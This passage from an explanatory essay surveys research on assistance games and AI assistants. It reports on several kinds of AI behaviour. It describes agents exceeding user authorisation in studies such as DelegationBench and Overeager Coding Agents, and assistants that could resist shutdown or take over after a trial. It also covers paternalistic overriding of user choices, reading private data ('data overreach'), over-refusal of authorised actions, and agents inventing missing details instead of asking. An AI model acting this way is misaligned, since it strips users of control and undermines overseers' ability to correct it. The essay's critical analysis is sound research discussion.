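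In his exchange with Russell, Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than a full description of them, so meta-learning could be progress towards a system with the right goals. But if the rule learns the wrong preferences, the system is no easier to switch off than one given those preferences directly.

A network that treats objections as evidence may need several before it stops. Suppose an assistant puts the odds that it is right at a million to one, and an objection is 100 times as likely when it is wrong. If continuing earns +1 when it is right and −2 when it is wrong, it should continue as long as the odds are better than 2 to 1. The first objection lowers the odds to 10,000 to 1 and the second to 100 to 1, so it continues. The third makes the odds even, so it stops. The Minecraft assistant stopped after only one broken block, but its users'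 plans resembled those it had trained on.

An assistant that predicts its user accurately may still not respond to correction. Carey describes a system that follows a person's orders for a trial period and takes over if it predicted those orders well. If the system can't tell two actions apart, its predictions will look perfect, and after taking over it may always carry out the worse action. A more direct test would be to give an assistant a long, consistent history, have the user object once, and see whether the assistant stops.

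Designers could include such objections in training and reward the assistant for obeying them immediately. But the assistant might then obey only objections that resemble those of the simulated users. If training included many pointless objections, an assistant that maximised reward would learn to discount them, like the robot with the random switch. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under several conditions, an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person never requests a shutdown when continuing would be better, and that the agent knows what the person has observed. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a user who objects because of something the assistant hasn't seen.

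### Do assistants ask when a request is incomplete?

Language models seldom ask users to clarify what they want. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They first compared the opening and final versions of 203 questions that three junior researchers had asked one of these agents. In 176 cases, the final version added information, usually a limit such as a time period or place, a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer.

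The researchers then removed this kind of information from standard test questions and gave them to three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. Most often, an agent showed no sign of noticing the gap. When it did notice, it usually stated an assumption and continued. The reports answered the original questions worse, but their citations were as accurate as before, so a user could receive a well-sourced answer to the wrong question. More of the search terms came neither from the user nor from anything the agents had read, which suggests the agents filled the gaps from priors learned in training.

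Stating an assumption did not reliably help. In three of four comparisons, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that had not noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because agents notice only the more serious gaps. Leaving out the user's preferences did less damage than leaving out limits or technical terms, and often caused no statistically significant loss.

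Even a model that can recognise the gap may not ask about it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites research in which models often identified a request as ambiguous when asked, yet answered it directly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports earlier findings that models ask too little, that this problem worsens as a conversation goes on, and that agents tend to invent missing details of a command instead of asking for them.

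Telling a model to ask more doesn't fix this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports experiments in which models with such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The paper proposes training with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which teaches the model what to ask. The other depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches it when to ask.

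Asking more questions doesn't necessarily produce better results. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that on programming tasks with a simulated user, performance often levelled off or declined as models asked more questions. A model trained to ask relevant questions that the user could answer did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

### A likely wish is not permission

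An assistant can know what the user wants done and still lack permission to do it. It might ask "Which of these two files do you mean?" to get information, or "May I delete this file permanently?" to get permission. The calculation for the meeting treats both questions as ways to find out what the user wants. It would therefore let an assistant that was 99% sure cancel the meeting without asking, although the user may consider the decision theirs to make.

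*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action. The models could approve the action, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Some pairs of scenarios differed only in the instruction. In one pair, the user either says "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" or asks only for a review of the calendar, and the proposed action in both cases is to move the meeting. When the instruction no longer requested the action, the models' approval rates fell by 78 to 100 percentage points.

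All ten models asked the user less often when they had to carry out the tasks themselves. In 48 of the scenarios, they received software tools and a way to ask the user, but no proposed action to judge. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. Pochampally notes that the two settings differed in several ways, including that the second didn't mention permission, so the cause is unclear. But testing models by having them judge a proposed action could make them look more cautious than they are in use.

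*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its user's instructions, and builds 286 tasks from them. According to Pochampally, agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under the ordinary pressures of a task than when an attacker had planted instructions, and less often when they asked first. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the typical mistake as an action that makes sense for the goal but that the user never approved. An agent that is good at inferring goals will think of more such actions.

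An assistant may sometimes be right to act without being asked. Three computer-science students labelled Pochampally's scenarios, and in 8 of the 12 where the user had not requested the action, the majority still thought the assistant should go ahead. Three students are a small sample, but their answers suggest that users would find an assistant tiresome if it never went beyond its instructions. However, as unrequested actions accumulate, a user who accepts each one may lose track of what the assistant has done on their behalf.

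Explicit rules remove much of the difficulty. When a written policy settled the matter, the three models that Pochampally tested made the right choice at least 97% of the time. For example, a user could write that the assistant may move internal meetings but must ask before deleting anything. But such rules cover only what someone thought to write down, and *Overeager Coding Agents* warns that a test that spells out the limits measures whether an agent can match text, not whether it can infer unstated limits.

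### Harmful goals and common limits

The assistance game includes only one person's preferences. Because the assistant shares the user's reward function, if it correctly infers that the user wants to hurt someone, that becomes its goal too. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* sets this problem aside and says that stopping an AI system from committing murder on its owner's orders would take even more work.

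A common proposal is to let an assistant adapt to each user only within limits that apply to everyone. Those limits should stay outside the reward that the assistant adapts. Suppose it scores replies by the user's satisfaction and subtracts 5 for harm to others. A user who would value a harmful reply at 6 will get it, and better personalisation makes the assistant more likely to detect that preference. A rule that excludes harmful replies before scoring applies no matter how much the user wants them. It would also protect against personalised reward models becoming worse at recognising unsafe answers, which Dong and colleagues measured in some models.

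But somebody has to set the limits, and a company or a majority may use them to impose its own tastes. The limits would then ignore unusual preferences, as averaged rewards do. The proposal is most convincing for serious harm to other people, on which users with very different tastes can agree. It is much weaker for things like crude humour or risky sports.

Limits on actions are also safer than limits based on what the assistant suspects about the user. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a harmful aim, and an assistant detects 90% of these users but wrongly suspects 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, it will suspect 90 correctly and 999 wrongly, so about eleven in twelve of the users it refuses will have no harmful aim. Pochampally cites a related finding that models are good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refuse authorised ones that look risky.

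### Protecting the user's ability to choose

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that following a user's intentions is not enough, even when the assistant is truthful and infers them correctly. The paper defines agency as people's power to control their present and future goals. Intentions depend on the outside world, which increasingly includes AI systems, so a system that optimises for satisfied intentions will tend to change or narrow them. People may not notice, because they can still feel in control after they have lost it.

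An assistant can narrow a user's choices without any persuasion, just by following its best estimate of what the user prefers. For example, a user might like two restaurants equally, while the assistant recommends whichever one the user has visited more often. If the user accepts half of the recommendations and otherwise picks at random, the restaurant that is ahead gets 75% of later visits. The records then appear to confirm that the user prefers it.

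Mitelut and colleagues simulated truthful, non-coercive assistants that recommended actions, and found that even random biases could grow in this way. Assistants that could affect people's values changed those values drastically, even though their influence was one or two orders of magnitude weaker than other influences. The researchers therefore want preserving long-term agency to be a separate objective, which the system may not trade against usefulness. They suggest a fixed limit on how much an assistant may influence values as a possible remedy in the simulation.

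It is hard to decide what preserves a person's agency. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to make this judgement, because people won't be able to predict the long-term effects of powerful systems. Inferring what preserves a user's agency is harder than inferring a goal, and an assistant that tried could override the user's clear wish in the name of their freedom. For example, someone who asks an assistant to choose all their meals may be giving up a choice they never enjoyed making. The researchers also acknowledge that modelling many people's future agency would take a lot of computation, and their argument concerns superhuman systems more than today's chatbots.

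Modest versions avoid some of these problems. The restaurant assistant could sometimes offer the less-visited option, or leave its own recommendations out of the evidence about what the user likes. An assistant could also use the method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which increases the influence of the user's actions.

### Serving what people would want on reflection

Momentary choices can be poor evidence of what someone wants. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes how its writer rewrote the article several times while frowning and cursing the keyboard. The writer asks whether this reveals a preference for writing and deleting articles. The writer also briefly wished, on a very bad day, that the world did not exist, and is glad that no superintelligence was ready to carry out that wish. An assistant that served considered preferences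 would help finish the article and ignore the wish.

The usual objection to this is paternalism, and the off-switch game shows how easily it could arise. If an assistant is 99% sure what the user would want on reflection, and believes the user decides wrongly more than about 2% of the time, it will calculate that it does better by not letting the user decide. This is the right answer for the toddler in the car, but the same calculation lets the assistant refuse an adult who orders dessert after asking for help with a diet, because of a judgement the adult never made. Protesting may not help the user either, since an assistant that expects poor decisions can count the protest as another.

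An assistant can get much of the benefit of estimating a person's considered preferences while leaving the decision to them. It can use the estimate to decide what to suggest, remind the person of the diet, and then order the dessert if they still want it. If the person has asked in advance for stricter treatment, as Carroll and colleagues' Alice did, the assistant could wait ten minutes before placing the order. The delay gives the earlier request some force, and the person still makes the final choice. This approach will sometimes serve an impulse that the person regrets, but that is much less harmful than an assistant that nobody can overrule.

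### What the assistant should not try to find out

An assistant that avoids bothering its user has a reason to look elsewhere for information. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) calls one form of this "data overreach" and gives the example of an agent that reads someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget. In the study, participants supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions go beyond the day's goals, including every action that opens private data.

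In the meeting example, asking lowers the assistant's score by 0.05 and reading the user's messages doesn't lower it at all, so the assistant reads them. The user might be willing to give up 0.1 to keep the messages private, but that preference affects the assistant's choice only if somebody includes it in the score. Meta-learning makes the problem worse, because an assistant that has practised on many users needs less evidence to guess a trait. A few late-night orders from a pharmacy might be enough for it to infer an illness.

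Such guesses can be useful and even tactful. A grieving user may prefer that the assistant adjust its tone rather than ask about the death, and people can't put some of their tastes into words. But a user can't correct a guess they don't know about, and the guess may affect later answers on unrelated subjects. A system that stores weights for a flight's price and number of stops can show them to the user, who can change or delete them. A casual reader would learn less from the two numbers Meta Reward Modeling keeps for each user, but the user can't tell what those numbers mean.
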